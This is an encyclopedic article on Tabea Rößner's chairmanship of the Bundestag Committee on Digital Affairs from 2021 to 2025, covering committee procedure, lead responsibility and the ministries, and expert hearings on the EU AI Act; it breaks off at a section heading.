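# Tabea Rößner as chair of the Bundestag Committee on Digital Affairs, 2021–2025

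## The committee and the powers of its chair

Tabea Rößner is a German journalist and politician of Alliance 90/The Greens who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. She chaired its Committee on Digital Affairs (Ausschuss für Digitales) from December 2021 to early 2025, during the 20th electoral term. For most of that term, the Greens governed in coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP. The committee questioned ministers and officials about digital policy, heard experts, and gave its opinion on bills, most of which other committees were responsible for.

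Rößner came to the post from media and consumer policy. She worked as a freelance journalist for the broadcasters Hessischer Rundfunk, RTL and ZDF until 2009, then sat on the Bundestag's culture and media committee. In 2017 she joined its committee for legal affairs and consumer protection. Her activity report, *Tabeas Tätigkeitsbericht 2021* (Rößner, 2021), describes a motion in which she pressed for wider transparency duties for online sales and comparison platforms. The Greens nominated her as chair in December 2021.

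### The committee

The Bundestag first set up a committee for digital policy, called Digital Agenda, in its 18th term (2013–2017). The *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), an official review of the following term, lists 21 members from the parliamentary groups, plus one who belonged to no group. In the 20th term, the committee had a shorter name and more members. The table compares those figures with the membership list in the *Wortprotokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim minutes of 20 September 2023.

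| Group | 19th term | 20th term (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 5 | 10 |
| CDU/CSU | 7 | 9 |
| Greens | 2 | 5 |
| FDP | 2 | 4 |
| AfD | 3 | 4 |
| The Left | 2 | 2 |
| Total from groups | 21 | 34 |
| Members without a group | 1 | 1 |

The three governing parties held 19 of the 34 seats. Rößner's own party held five, so the Greens could carry nothing without their partners.

Bundestag committees get most of their work by referral. The plenary, meaning the full parliament, sends each bill, motion or report to a lead committee (federführend), which handles it and recommends how the plenary should vote. The plenary usually also names several advisory committees (mitberatend), which give the lead committee an opinion but do not write the recommendation. For example, the agenda in the *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of 13 December 2023, lists eleven referred papers.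 The digital committee led on one of them, a technology assessment report on AI and distributed ledgers in public administration. The health committee led on two bills on the same agenda, which dealt with health data and digital health care.

Section 62 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure also lets a committee take up a subject within its remit without waiting for a referral. The digital committee used this right of self-initiated business (Selbstbefassung) to call in ministers and heads of agencies. *Plenum im Kleinen oder Ort der Verhandlung* (Siefken 2018) points out that the right does not extend to law-making: a committee cannot start a bill of its own, and on the bills it receives it can only make a recommendation, which the plenary accepts or rejects.

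In a public hearing, invited experts make statements and then answer members' questions. The group coordinators (Obleute), who agree the agenda and speaking times on behalf of their parliamentary groups, plan these hearings. In Rößner's committee, they met on the morning of a session.

Siefken argues that the parliamentary groups, their working parties and their specialist rapporteurs usually settle the important questions before the committee meets, and that very little open-ended discussion across party lines takes place in the committee room. If he is right, the minutes are good evidence of what Rößner and others said, but much weaker evidence of who influenced a decision.

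### What the chair could decide

Rößner opened and closed the sessions, called the speakers, applied the agreed speaking times and put questions to the vote. Anna Kassautzki of the SPD presided in her absence on 8 November 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The chair also spoke for the committee to its guests. When Claudia Plattner, the new president of the federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), warned members in September 2023 that the threat of attacks was serious, Rößner replied on the committee's behalf that Plattner was carrying owls to Athens, a German idiom for doing something needless.

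Members questioned experts in a dialogue. Each group had a block of time, typically three to five minutes, that covered both questions and answers, so a long answer left less time for further questions. At hearings Rößner told experts to reply at once, without waiting for her to call them. A gong sounded ten seconds before the time ran out. At a hearing in October 2023, Rößner explained that the committee had introduced the gong because speakers kept overrunning, according to the Bundestag's minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 46. Sitzung* (2023). At the same hearing, Roxana Radu of the University of Oxford announced three trends in internet governance but ran out of time after the second. When she asked for thirty more seconds, Rößner refused, said that stopping people was not a pleasant task, and suggested that Radu fit the rest into her answers.

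The chair had some discretion over hearings. In the first round of questions the groups spoke in order of size; in later rounds the chair set the order, and the committee could shorten the rounds if time was short. For the October hearing the committee allowed up to nine experts: two for each of the two largest groups, one for each of the other four, and one for the chair. This gave Rößner the modest power to bring in an expert beyond her own group's allotment.

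Rößner could also allow something the rules did not cover, provided nobody objected. On 20 September 2023 Anke Domscheit-Berg, then of the Left, had to speak in a plenary debate while the committee discussed the budget of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. She asked to take both of her question slots together, ahead of the other groups. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD would accept a change in the order, but not the smallest group speaking first for double the time. Rößner suggested fitting Domscheit-Berg in before the plenary debate began. Domscheit-Berg doubted that there would be time and asked whether, if there wasn't, she could put her questions by video link. Rößner thought this possible, although it was not among the exceptions the committee had defined for remote participation. Rößner asked for members' agreement and noted that Domscheit-Berg could not vote by video link.

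An exchange about the budget on 13 December 2023 shows the limits of the chair's powers. The coalition had replaced its amendments after the digital committee had voted on them. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU complained that this undermined the idea of an advisory committee. Rößner answered that the new texts had arrived two minutes after the sitting closed, and that she had sent them to all the coordinators and asked for comments, without result. Zimmermann shared the procedural complaint but saw no need for a second vote, because the change only separated the years 2023 and 2024. Rößner agreed with Brandl that the procedure was wrong, but the budget committee had set the deadline, and she could only offer to pass on the members' displeasure.

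### The dispute over speaking time

The same session opened with an argument about members who belonged to no parliamentary group. Such members sit on committees in an advisory capacity, so they may speak but not vote. The committee already had one, Joana Cotar, formerly of the AfD, and Domscheit-Berg became the second when the Left's parliamentary group dissolved in December 2023.

Rößner put forward a resolution that the coordinators had agreed on that morning. For each debated item, an advisory member would get half a group's speaking time, up to two minutes, and would speak only once even if there were several rounds. The same limit applied at public hearings. Advisory members would learn in advance which items the coordinators had postponed or chosen for debate, but would not receive the minutes of the coordinators' meetings. They could sit anywhere except in a group's rows. Rößner said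 the committee already worked this way and only lacked a formal decision.

Domscheit-Berg asked whether two rounds of three minutes each, six in total for each group, would give her a minute and a half or two minutes. Rößner said that only the first round counted. Domscheit-Berg replied that a majority could exploit this by holding a first round of two minutes, which would give her one, and a second of five, which would give her nothing. She called the rule highly undemocratic and asked for that to be recorded in the minutes. She proposed using half of a group's total time over all rounds instead, while keeping the two-minute cap.

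The two versions differ only when the first round is shorter than four minutes. With two rounds of five minutes, she would have had two minutes under either. But her example described that afternoon's debate on the AI Act, for which the coordinators had planned two rounds of three minutes, so the choice of formula made a difference of thirty seconds to her time.

Rößner replied that the committee had settled on this rule for Cotar and that nobody had raised concerns then. Tobias Bacherle, a fellow Green, reminded Domscheit-Berg that she had been present when the coordinators made the arrangement. He said the first round had never been the shorter one, though he conceded that the resolution did not guarantee this. Zimmermann responded more sharply and rejected the insinuation of bad faith. He also raised the issue of proportionality, saying that in a four-minute round, three members without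 a group would have six minutes between them, while a group with nine or ten members on the committee would have four. He added that the SPD and the CDU/CSU reserved the right to reopen the question.

Rößner defended the agreement that the government and opposition coordinators had reached together and did not offer to amend it. She repeated that the first round had always been the longer one and called the vote. The committee adopted the text against the votes of the AfD. Domscheit-Berg was right about the wording, since nothing in the resolution prevented a short first round. She had to rely on the coordinators to keep to their usual practice, and she would now learn only the results of their meetings.

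### Guests and hearings

The committee spent much of its public time hearing from members of the government and other officials. Interior minister Nancy Faeser came in May 2022, and digital minister Volker Wissing appeared more than once. On 15 November 2023, housing minister Klara Geywitz reported on her ministry's digital plans, mainly "smart cities", according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Plattner visited in September 2023, on her eightieth day in office, and told members that a serious attack was only a matter of time. When Zimmermann asked what her "big solution" looked like, she called for one body that could supply a full picture of the situation at any moment and take charge in an emergency.

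The hearing on international digital policy on 18 October 2023 was about a strategy the government was still drafting. In her introduction, Rößner called digital technologies instruments of power, shaped by large companies and by states that want more control over the internet. She argued for common and transparent international rules, and recalled a committee trip to Kenya where members met content moderators, who screen posts for platforms.

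All eight experts who spoke wanted a strategy, but they differed over what should come first. Julia Pohle of the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, saw a contradiction in the draft. Germany had long supported the "multistakeholder" model, in which the state is one of many equal parties in running the internet, but it now also stressed digital sovereignty and agreements between governments. She proposed choosing the approach separately for each layer. Technical protocols could stay with the multistakeholder bodies, while cybersecurity was a task for states. Daniel Voelsen of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) wanted to defend the freedoms that still existed online before attempting anything more ambitious, because some governments were using the United Nations to make the digital order more authoritarian.

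Others were more concerned with Germany's capacity to act. Christoph Tovar of the industry association Bitkom said that ministries took so long to agree among themselves that Germany often entered negotiations in Brussels after much had been settled. He advised them to start campaigning for the points they did agree on. Julian Ringhof, who had recently left the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the SPD's Armand Zorn that companies drive technical standards, and that sending five officials to a standards body would achieve nothing. Berhan Taye, an independent researcher who thanked Bacherle and the Greens for her invitation, spoke about the people who moderate content and label training data for less than the minimum wage. She said a German strategy could not leave them out.

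The committee scheduled at least five hearings besides those on artificial intelligence. The Bundestag's agendas (*Tagesordnungen*) list digitalisation and sustainability for the 22nd session, Web 3.0 and the metaverse for the 24th, and responsibility for cybersecurity for 25 January 2023. They also list data policy for the 67th session in June 2024 and open-source software for the 77th in December 2024.

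Rößner chaired the 80th session on 29 January 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025). The previous committee had met 85 times in a term about half a year longer, so the pace was much the same. Of those 85 sessions, 74 were closed and 11 were public hearings and expert talks. Dividing the sessions of Rößner's term the same way would be misleading, because her committee often mixed public and closed business in a single sitting.

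### Public or private

Members decided item by item whether to meet in public. On 13 December 2023, for example, the session began behind closed doors, and the livestream started only when the committee reached its public items. In September they had agreed by consensus to open two of that day's ten items, along with three items planned for later sessions, including a visit by the defence minister.

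The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 13. Sitzung in Geschäftsordnungsangelegenheiten* (2022) covers a November 2022 hearing on the coalition's motion to change the rules of procedure to make committees more open. Under the change, each committee could decide by majority to meet in public, either permanently or only for certain subjects.

In 2025, after Rößner had left, the successor committee under Hansjörg Durz of the CSU decided to meet in private by default. Ermert reported in *Digital Committee meets in private* that 21 civil society groups had protested in a letter published by the digital policy association D64. The groups argued that a committee that wants ideas and expertise from civil society has to offer transparency and a chance to take part. Anna Lührmann, the committee's Green vice-chair, called the blanket exclusion of the public fatal.

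Durz answered that nothing had changed. He said Rößner's committee had itself resolved on 25 January 2023 that its meetings would generally be closed to the public, and had opened individual items by resolution. Johannes Schätzl of the SPD said the same. Both men had an interest in playing down the decision, but both had sat on the earlier committee, and its minutes from September and December 2023 confirm their account of the procedure.

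Any difference lies in how often the majority opens meetings to the public. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025) for 10 September begins with government reports on the US AI Action Plan and on the EU's planned regulation against child sexual abuse material, neither marked as public. Four months later, however, the committee held a public discussion with the new digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026).

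## Limited lead responsibility and the Digital Ministry

When Rößner became chair, the committee had almost no experience leading on legislation. Between 2017 and 2021 the plenary gave it the lead on four papers, none of them a bill. They were the government's strategy for carrying out its digital plans, an outline of its data strategy, the data strategy itself, and a European Commission paper on data. The Bundestag's review of that term records that the committee took note of all four on 19 May 2021; the first had been pending since February 2019.

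Instead, the committee discussed topics it had chosen itself at almost every session. For example, members questioned representatives of Google, Facebook and Twitter, and discussed with a Facebook representative how an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Such sessions could draw attention to a problem, but members had no text to amend.

### Why other committees usually led

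The plenary usually gives the lead to the committee that matches the responsible ministry. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 80. Sitzung* (2025), the agenda for 29 January 2025, shows how closely the two can correspond. It lists eight EU papers and names the ministry that reported to parliament on each. The Interior Ministry reported on three, which went to the interior committee; the Justice Ministry on three, which went to the legal affairs committee; and the Labour Ministry on one, which went to the labour committee. The Chancellery reported on the eighth, which concerned action against racism, and the interior committee took the lead.

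One of the three Justice papers was a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The digital committee only advised on it, although AI was one of the committee's main subjects.

Until December 2021 the committee had no obvious partner in the government. A decree by the Chancellor on 8 December 2021 moved the "operative" digital projects from the Chancellery to Wissing's ministry, according to a CDU/CSU parliamentary question printed in the Bundestag's *Umsetzungs- und Finanzierungsstand der „operativen Vorhaben der Digitalpolitik“* (2024). But the ministry was also responsible for transport, and much of its legislation had little to do with the committee. Kluckert (2024), a parliamentary state secretary there, sent Brandl a list of bills on which the ministry led, which included the DDG and a telecoms bill but also a bill on the German weather service. A mobility data bill was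 in preparation.

Other ministries kept large parts of digital policy. The Economic Affairs and Justice ministries handled the AI Act, the Health Ministry handled digital health care, and the Interior Ministry was reviewing Huawei's place in the mobile networks. Responsibility for the DDG was also split, because the law fell to the Digital Ministry, but the Federal Network Agency, which was to enforce much of it, belonged to Economic Affairs. The government therefore had to settle in its draft how to finance the agency's extra needs.

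Members saw the effects of this division on 29 November 2023, when two ministries reported jointly on the Data Act, an EU regulation on access to data from connected devices. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 52. Sitzung* (2023), Anna Christmann, for Economic Affairs, spoke first. Kluckert, for the Digital Ministry, began by saying that her colleague had really already said everything.

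Questions about the next steps were harder to answer. Anna Kassautzki of the SPD asked who would supervise the rules in Germany. Kluckert confirmed that the Federal Network Agency was under discussion and suggested that the motor transport authority might supervise data from cars. Franziska Hoppermann of the CDU/CSU wanted a timetable with milestones but learned only that everything had to be ready by 2025. When she asked about research data, Christmann replied that neither of the two ministries was responsible for further national rules. The FDP later introduced its own research data bill, and the education and research committee took the lead on it.

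### What the digital committee did lead on

In Rößner's term the committee led on at least eight papers, including two government bills.

| Paper | Type | When the committee dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU regulation | 2023 |
| Evaluation of the eIDAS regulation on electronic identity | European Commission report | November 2023 |
| AI and distributed ledgers in public administration | Technology assessment | November and December 2023 |
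| Data mining | Technology assessment | November 2023 |
| DDG | Government bill | January to March 2024 |
| Services for managing users' consent | Government regulation | October 2024 |
| Faster expansion of telecoms networks | Government bill | October 2024 |
| Abolition of the DSA | AfD motion | January 2025 |

The AI Act was an exception to the usual pattern. Rößner told members in December 2023 that the committee had lead responsibility for it, yet the officials who reported on the negotiations came from the ministries for Economic Affairs and Justice. The responsible ministry therefore did not always determine which committee took the lead, and the plenary had some room to choose when several ministries shared a subject.

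The digital committee usually had only an advisory role, but it led on the DDG, which gave it more influence over the bill. The plenary referred the bill to it on 18 January 2024, with fourteen other committees advising. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024), the committee's recommendation of 20 March, proposed changes to eleven sections of the bill's main article. Rößner signed it as chair and was also one of its five rapporteurs. At least ten of the advisory committees dealt with the bill that same day, and several simply endorsed the coalition's amendments. The plenary passed the bill a day later on the digital committee's recommendation, as the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2024) records.

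The plenary first debated the telecoms bill much later in the term, on 11 October 2024, and gave the digital committee the lead, according to the Bundestag's *Regierung will Rahmenbedingungen für TK-Netzausbau verbessern* (2024). The committee held a public hearing five days later and, on the same day, issued its recommendation on the consent regulation in a second Bundestag document titled *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024). That regulation concerned independent services that manage people's consent on their behalf, for instance to storing data on their devices.

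Both bills came from Wissing's ministry and fit the general rule that the committee led on legislation when the Digital Ministry was responsible and the subject was digital rather than transport.

### One afternoon's referrals

In an ordinary week, on 13 December 2023, the digital committee's agenda included eleven referred papers. The committee led on only one, the technology assessment on AI. It had already discussed the assessment in November and now recommended that the plenary take note of it. The health committee led on three of the other papers, the interior and agriculture committees on two each, and the transport, environment and economic affairs committees on one each.

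The two health bills were the most important papers for digital policy. Members had wanted to debate them together but withdrew the request because time was short. According to the Bundestag's minutes, the committee then gave its opinion that afternoon without discussing either bill. It endorsed both, along with six amendments to the first and thirty-three to the second. The coalition voted in favour of the bills, the AfD voted against, and the CDU/CSU abstained.

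Some of the other papers had little connection with the committee's work. The committee advised on a motion about preventing terrorist attacks and a report about discrimination against Sinti and Roma. It was also due to advise on the future of the railways, but postponed the item because the transport committee had withdrawn its request for an opinion.

The last paper shows how uncertain the boundaries between the committees' responsibilities were. The economic affairs committee led on a Commission report about EU rules that protect businesses selling through online platforms. Five weeks later, the digital committee received the lead on the DDG, which implemented the same rules as well as the DSA.

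Brandl's complaint about the replaced budget amendments arose from this same weak position. He said the new texts had arrived at 13:30 that day, while ministers were answering questions in the plenary, which left no time to examine them. He conceded that his group would probably have voted the same way regardless of their content, but objected to the procedure. Rößner could only tell him "we are the wrong committee here".

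The committee debated none of the referred papers that afternoon. It spent the public part of its meeting on the AI Act and Wissing, two items it had put on the agenda itself.

### Wissing before the committee

Wissing came to Rößner's committee at least three times. The Bundestag's *Ausschusssitzung* (2022), a dated photograph, shows him there on 16 February 2022, about two months after he took office. He came again in spring 2023 and that December, when Johannes Schätzl of the SPD mentioned the spring visit while greeting him. In spring Wissing had reported that 5G covered 87 per cent of Germany's area, and by December the figure was 89 per cent.

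At the December meeting, Wissing was due at 16:15, and members had to finish before several parliamentary groups met at 17:00. The coordinators had planned two rounds of questions with five minutes for each group, but Rößner dropped the second. She called this very regrettable, since the minister had set aside plenty of time, and invited him to continue the discussion on another occasion. The sitting closed at 16:52.

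Wissing spent much of his opening statement on broadband. He said that a quarter of households had fibre connections and that the federal government had approved 436 subsidised projects that year, with €3.6 billion in support. Schätzl asked how the ministry would involve parliament in its evaluation of the subsidies, since parliament decides the budget. Wissing answered that the government first had to carry out its own evaluation, and would then present the results and hear members' views before drawing conclusions.

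In her two minutes, Domscheit-Berg asked for a yes or no on whether the guaranteed minimum internet speed would rise in 2024. Wissing promised a written reply. She then said that his ministry's data centres were increasing from seven in 2019 to eleven by 2027, although the federal government had been trying to reduce their number since 2015. Wissing asked for her source, which was his own ministry's answer to a question she had submitted. He again promised a reply, and the committee asked for a supplementary report by the first week of January.

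Brandl argued that Germany's progress was slow partly because of how the government had divided responsibility for digital policy. He said members had just discussed the AI Act with Economic Affairs and Justice, and the Digital Ministry and its minister had played no part. He liked what Wissing had said about the law in the press, but did not have the impression that Wissing's views had made it into the negotiations.

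Wissing called this a particularly poor example. He had represented Germany at the G7 and G20, and had personally proposed that the G7 draw up a code of conduct for AI developers, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. He said the ministries coordinated closely and reached common positions quickly. Germany had taken a single, clear position at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers the week before.

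The earlier part of the session partly supports each man. Franziska Brantner, the state secretary from Economic Affairs, had opened by thanking the Justice Ministry for its cooperation and had not mentioned the Digital Ministry. She traced the joint German, French and Italian position to a meeting of economy ministers in Rome. But Brandl was wrong to say that the officials had not mentioned Wissing's view. When Barbara Benkstein of the AfD quoted it to them, Brantner said Wissing was absolutely right, and Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry said he had spoken for the whole government. Wissing showed that he had a role in the international talks, but he did not name a provision of the AI Act that his ministry had changed.

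Maik Außendorf of the Greens defended the division of work. He told Brandl he was glad that digital expertise was spread across the ministries, and that each of the government's representatives that day had already achieved more than the previous state minister for digital affairs, who came from Brandl's side. This was mostly a party jibe, but he made a better case a few minutes later when he pointed to smart electricity meters, online public services and the planned basic child allowance, which all needed digital systems that experts in the subject had to help design.

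Rößner took no side in the exchange. Earlier that afternoon, speaking as a Green member rather than as chair, she had raised a different problem of divided responsibility. She said Germany had about 200 product safety authorities and had already found it very difficult to organise supervision under the DSA. She was concerned with enforcement and did not call for a stronger digital ministry.

### The digital strategy

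Wissing's ministry was also responsible for the government's digital strategy, which it sent to parliament on 31 August 2022 (Bundestag, 2022). The strategy covered the whole government, so other ministries had to deliver much of it. In a parliamentary question, the CDU/CSU counted 135 targets and asked how far the government had got with each and when it would brief the digital committee on its monitoring. The Digital Ministry replied on 8 December 2023 (Bundestag, 2023), five days before Wissing's visit.

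During that visit, Außendorf asked whether the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which the government had commissioned to measure the strategy's effects, had any first results. Neither Wissing nor Benjamin Brake, his head of digital policy, gave any. Wissing praised the strategy's advisory council and passed the question to Brake, who explained that the council would stop hearing projects one by one and start grouping those with similar difficulties.

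The industry association Bitkom separately tracked a different list of 334 digital projects. By its count, the government had completed 115 of them, or 34 per cent, by 1 January 2025. Another 184 were under way and 35 had not begun. Wissing, however, said at the government's 2024 Digital Summit that Germany's digital reputation was worse than the reality, according to heise online's *Digital summit* (2024).

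The best completion rates came from ministries with specialised subjects. Bitkom credited Health with completing 10 of its 17 projects, Labour 13 of 23 and Finance 8 of 15. These figures partly support Außendorf's position, because ministries outside Wissing's control could evidently finish digital projects. But they are weak evidence about the structure as a whole, because a simple count weights minor changes and major reforms equally, and projects that need several ministries to agree are likely to take longer.

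### The separate ministry of 2025

The next government created the kind of ministry Brandl had wanted, a Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger, without responsibility for transport. The Bundestag gave its digital committee a matching name. If the old division of ministries had kept the committee from taking lead responsibility, the committee should have taken it more often after the change.

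There are signs that it did. In June 2025 the committee led on a telecoms bill from the new coalition's parliamentary groups and recommended it unchanged (Bundestag, 2025). The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026) shows it leading on government papers about open data in January 2026. The agenda for 25 March 2026 gave it the lead on two government bills (Bundestag, *Tagesordnung 23. Sitzung*, 2026). One implements the Data Act, and the other the EU's Data Governance Act, which sets rules for sharing data.

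| Agenda | Referred items | Lead | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 29 January 2025 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 25 March 2026 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The difference in numbers is of limited use because the January 2025 agenda came at the end of the term and 17 of its 26 items were AfD papers, some on subjects as remote from digital policy as pharmacies and arms exports. The types of paper the committee led on are more informative. In the two earlier sessions they were a technology assessment and an opposition motion, while in March 2026 both were government bills.

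The Data Act is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In 2023 two ministries reported on it together and could not say who would supervise it. By 2026 the digital committee had the lead on the implementing bill. Work was still slow under the new ministry. Christmann had told members that everything had to be in place by mid-2025, but the bill was still in committee nine months later.

Digital policy remained divided among ministries after the new ministry was created. According to Bitkom, the new ministry led on 59 of the new government's 212 digital projects, or 28 per cent, while Economic Affairs led on 30 and Interior on 26. The transport committee led on a traffic data bill that appeared on the same March agenda, and the digital committee advised.

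The structure of the ministries therefore explains much, but not all, of why the committee seldom led. Under Wissing, Rößner's committee had already led on two government bills, and also on the AI Act, although his ministry was not in charge of it. The data bills of 2026 also followed from EU laws that Germany had to implement under any government. A lead role did not guarantee influence over the text either. The coalition's parliamentary groups proposed the changes to the DDG, and the successor committee made no changes to its telecoms bill.

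## Hearings and debates on artificial intelligence

The committee dealt with the AI Act from the first year of Rößner's chairmanship. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. It allowed high-risk uses, for instance in recruitment, medicine and policing, if providers met standards for data, documentation and human oversight and checked their systems for compliance before selling them. For some systems, including chatbots, the only duty was to disclose that they were AI. Most other systems carried no new duties. The effect of the rules therefore depended largely on the definitions of AI and high risk, and witnesses disagreed about both.

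### The draft AI Act, September 2022

The committee heard eight experts on the draft on 26 September 2022, nine weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cover sheet of the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) names Rößner as chair, but her deputy Anna Kassautzki presided. In her opening remarks, Kassautzki said that only trustworthy innovation could benefit society and that people's self-determination had to come first. Rößner does not speak in the transcript. Sabine Grützmacher and Tobias Bacherle asked the Greens' questions.

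Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf who was standing in for the industry association KI Bundesverband, made the broadest criticism of the draft. He said its definition of AI included every statistical method, so a pocket calculator would qualify. He thought the high-risk category was just as vague, because even a Google search could in theory cause someone psychological harm. When Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU asked how much AI the category would cover, he guessed close to 100 per cent.

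Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members inspect cars, lifts and medical devices, cited estimates of 5 to 15 per cent. Glauner's figure is hard to reconcile with the draft, whose annex of sensitive uses did not include web search. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, reminded committee members that the Act would permit high-risk systems but hold them to higher standards, much as the EU already did with dangerous chemicals.

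Michael Backes, head of the CISPA research centre for information security, agreed with Glauner that the definition was too broad. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated decisions, wanted to keep it broad. She argued that a system's risk does not depend on its complexity, and cited a very simple Dutch system that a court had stopped on human rights grounds. Oliver Suchy of the trade union federation DGB feared that a narrow definition would leave out software used to manage employees.

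Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, started from nearly the same premise as Angela Müller. He said it made no difference whether someone discriminated with deep learning or with punch cards. But he concluded that organisations should answer for the consequences of whatever method they used, and that the law should ban a short list of practices and allow the rest. Müller wanted public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before and during each use, because the risk depends on the context and is hard to determine in advance for a whole category. She also wanted associations to have the right to sue, since people in the welfare or criminal justice systems may find it hard to defend themselves and individual victims of discrimination are often hard to identify. Liability after the event will miss many such victims, so her position is the stronger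 one on public authorities.

Andrulis was more persuasive about costs, saying that a company like Amazon Web Services could hire whole teams to write documentation, while his own firm had to divert scarce staff. He said exemptions for start-ups would help little, because large customers would pass their own obligations on to suppliers. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked him whether the draft strengthened or weakened his competitiveness, and Andrulis said it currently weakened it. Suchy and Catelijne Muller replied that clear rules would help smaller firms too. Suchy said that German companies used little AI because managers and employees did not trust it.

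Backes's main concern was research. He welcomed a proposed exemption for it and wanted the rules to apply to start-ups only once they were established. He also wanted the same rules across Europe for "sandboxes", where developers test systems under supervision, so that companies would not choose the country with the laxest tests. Glauner, by contrast, saw nothing wrong with 27 national AI laws competing with one another.

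The witnesses also argued about who should check high-risk systems. Under the draft, most providers of stand-alone software would assess their own systems. Parsa Marvi of the SPD compared this to doing the roadworthiness test on one's own car. Bühler agreed and said that schoolchildren did not mark their own dictations. He added that an AI-controlled toy would escape independent testing because toys did not already need it. Suchy could not see the point of a high-risk category that providers policed themselves. Glauner remarked that the Act would make some people a lot of money, but said he did not mean the TÜV companies, which would profit from compulsory testing. Angela Müller accepted self-assessment in some areas if public registers let outsiders check the results.

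### Biometric surveillance

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left raised biometric surveillance most persistently. The coalition agreement promised to use EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, but the draft law banned only "remote" identification. Domscheit-Berg asked whether it would protect her from someone who scanned her face from the opposite seat on the underground.

Angela Müller doubted that the ban would give full protection. It applied only to law enforcement, so schools, transport operators and private companies could still use the technology. It also covered only live identification, although identifying demonstrators later from recorded video was no less of a problem for their rights. Because of the exceptions, the cameras and software would still be installed, and people who could not tell whether a system was running might stay away from a protest. Catelijne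 Muller added that the draft still allowed systems that sort people by characteristics such as skin colour or claim to read their emotions.

Both women opposed a general exemption for national security, which member states were then discussing. In May 2023, Domscheit-Berg reported that federal ministries and agencies were using more than 100 AI systems, but that the government had refused to tell her anything about those used by the police and intelligence services.

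### Generative AI, May 2023

General-purpose models received little attention at the first hearing. Andrulis said that they would concentrate capabilities in a few companies, and Glauner warned that the new rules could make volunteers liable for open-source software that others misused. Catelijne Muller said at the end of her statement that she hoped someone would ask her about these models, but no one did. General-purpose models were the only item on the agenda at the next hearing, on 24 May 2023.

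Rößner presided this time. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), she described a tension between promoting new business models in Europe and controlling risks to fundamental rights, the rule of law, consumers, personal data and security. She wanted clear rules that would give companies legal certainty and protect the people affected. At best, she said, these rules would create a market for trustworthy generative AI "Made in Europe", with careful handling of sensitive data, high transparency standards and effective supervision.

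Rößner noted that hers was the lead committee on the AI Act and had already discussed many of its details. It planned to question the government again two sessions later and to invite a representative of the European Commission. She summarised the European Parliament's proposals, such as requiring providers to disclose AI-generated content, but did not say how strictly the Act should treat the models themselves.

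The witnesses disagreed mainly on that point. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, proposed rules at three levels:

1. All foundation models would meet a few minimum standards, for example on training data and hate speech.
2. Most duties, including risk management, would apply to particular high-risk uses, such as medicine or employment.
3. Companies along the supply chain would have rights to information from one another, because none of them alone would know enough to comply with the Act.

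Hacker argued that no developer could work through a million possible uses in advance. He also feared that high fixed costs would leave the market to Google and Microsoft. He disclosed that he had advised the European Parliament. He said its text reflected some of his ideas but still put risk management at the wrong level.

Andrulis went further and questioned whether the makers of a basic technology should have such duties at all. He said nobody holds a computer's manufacturer to account for nasty letters written on it. He added that Aleph Alpha could neither predict nor control what its customers did with its models. Rasmus Rothe, chair of the KI Bundesverband, wanted private certification bodies to test AI, arguing that legislation could not keep up. Funke-Kaiser asked what complying with the Act would cost, but Rothe could not give an estimate while the text kept changing.

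Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Andrulis's view. She compared a foundation model to clay, a product built on it to a vase, and the user to the vase's buyer. The supplier must make sure the clay is not toxic, the potter decides what to make of it, and the buyer can put flowers in the vase or hit someone over the head with it. She concluded that all three should be liable for what they control. Her argument is stronger against Andrulis's computer analogy than against Hacker's position. A model's bias carries over to every product built with it, and only the developer knows the training data well, but Hacker's minimum standards would cover part of this.

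Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam said that nobody could yet list all the risks, so the law should require continuous monitoring after release. She opposed leaving providers to decide which risks were foreseeable, and proposed independent audits and access for researchers. She also pointed out that providers' terms of use already regulated their customers in practice. Some terms banned reverse engineering, which hampered competitors and independent auditors, and others shifted all responsibility for a model's output to the user.

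Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, had asked ChatGPT for his own CV. It described him as a lawyer, although he is a computer scientist, and made up most of the other details. He found this laughable, but asked what would happen if an employer, landlord or insurer relied on such a text. Kelber thought existing data protection law was a good starting point, but criticised it for leaving all liability with the last company in the chain. He wanted more specialised rules as well, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights at every stage from collecting data to using the system.

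### What Rößner asked

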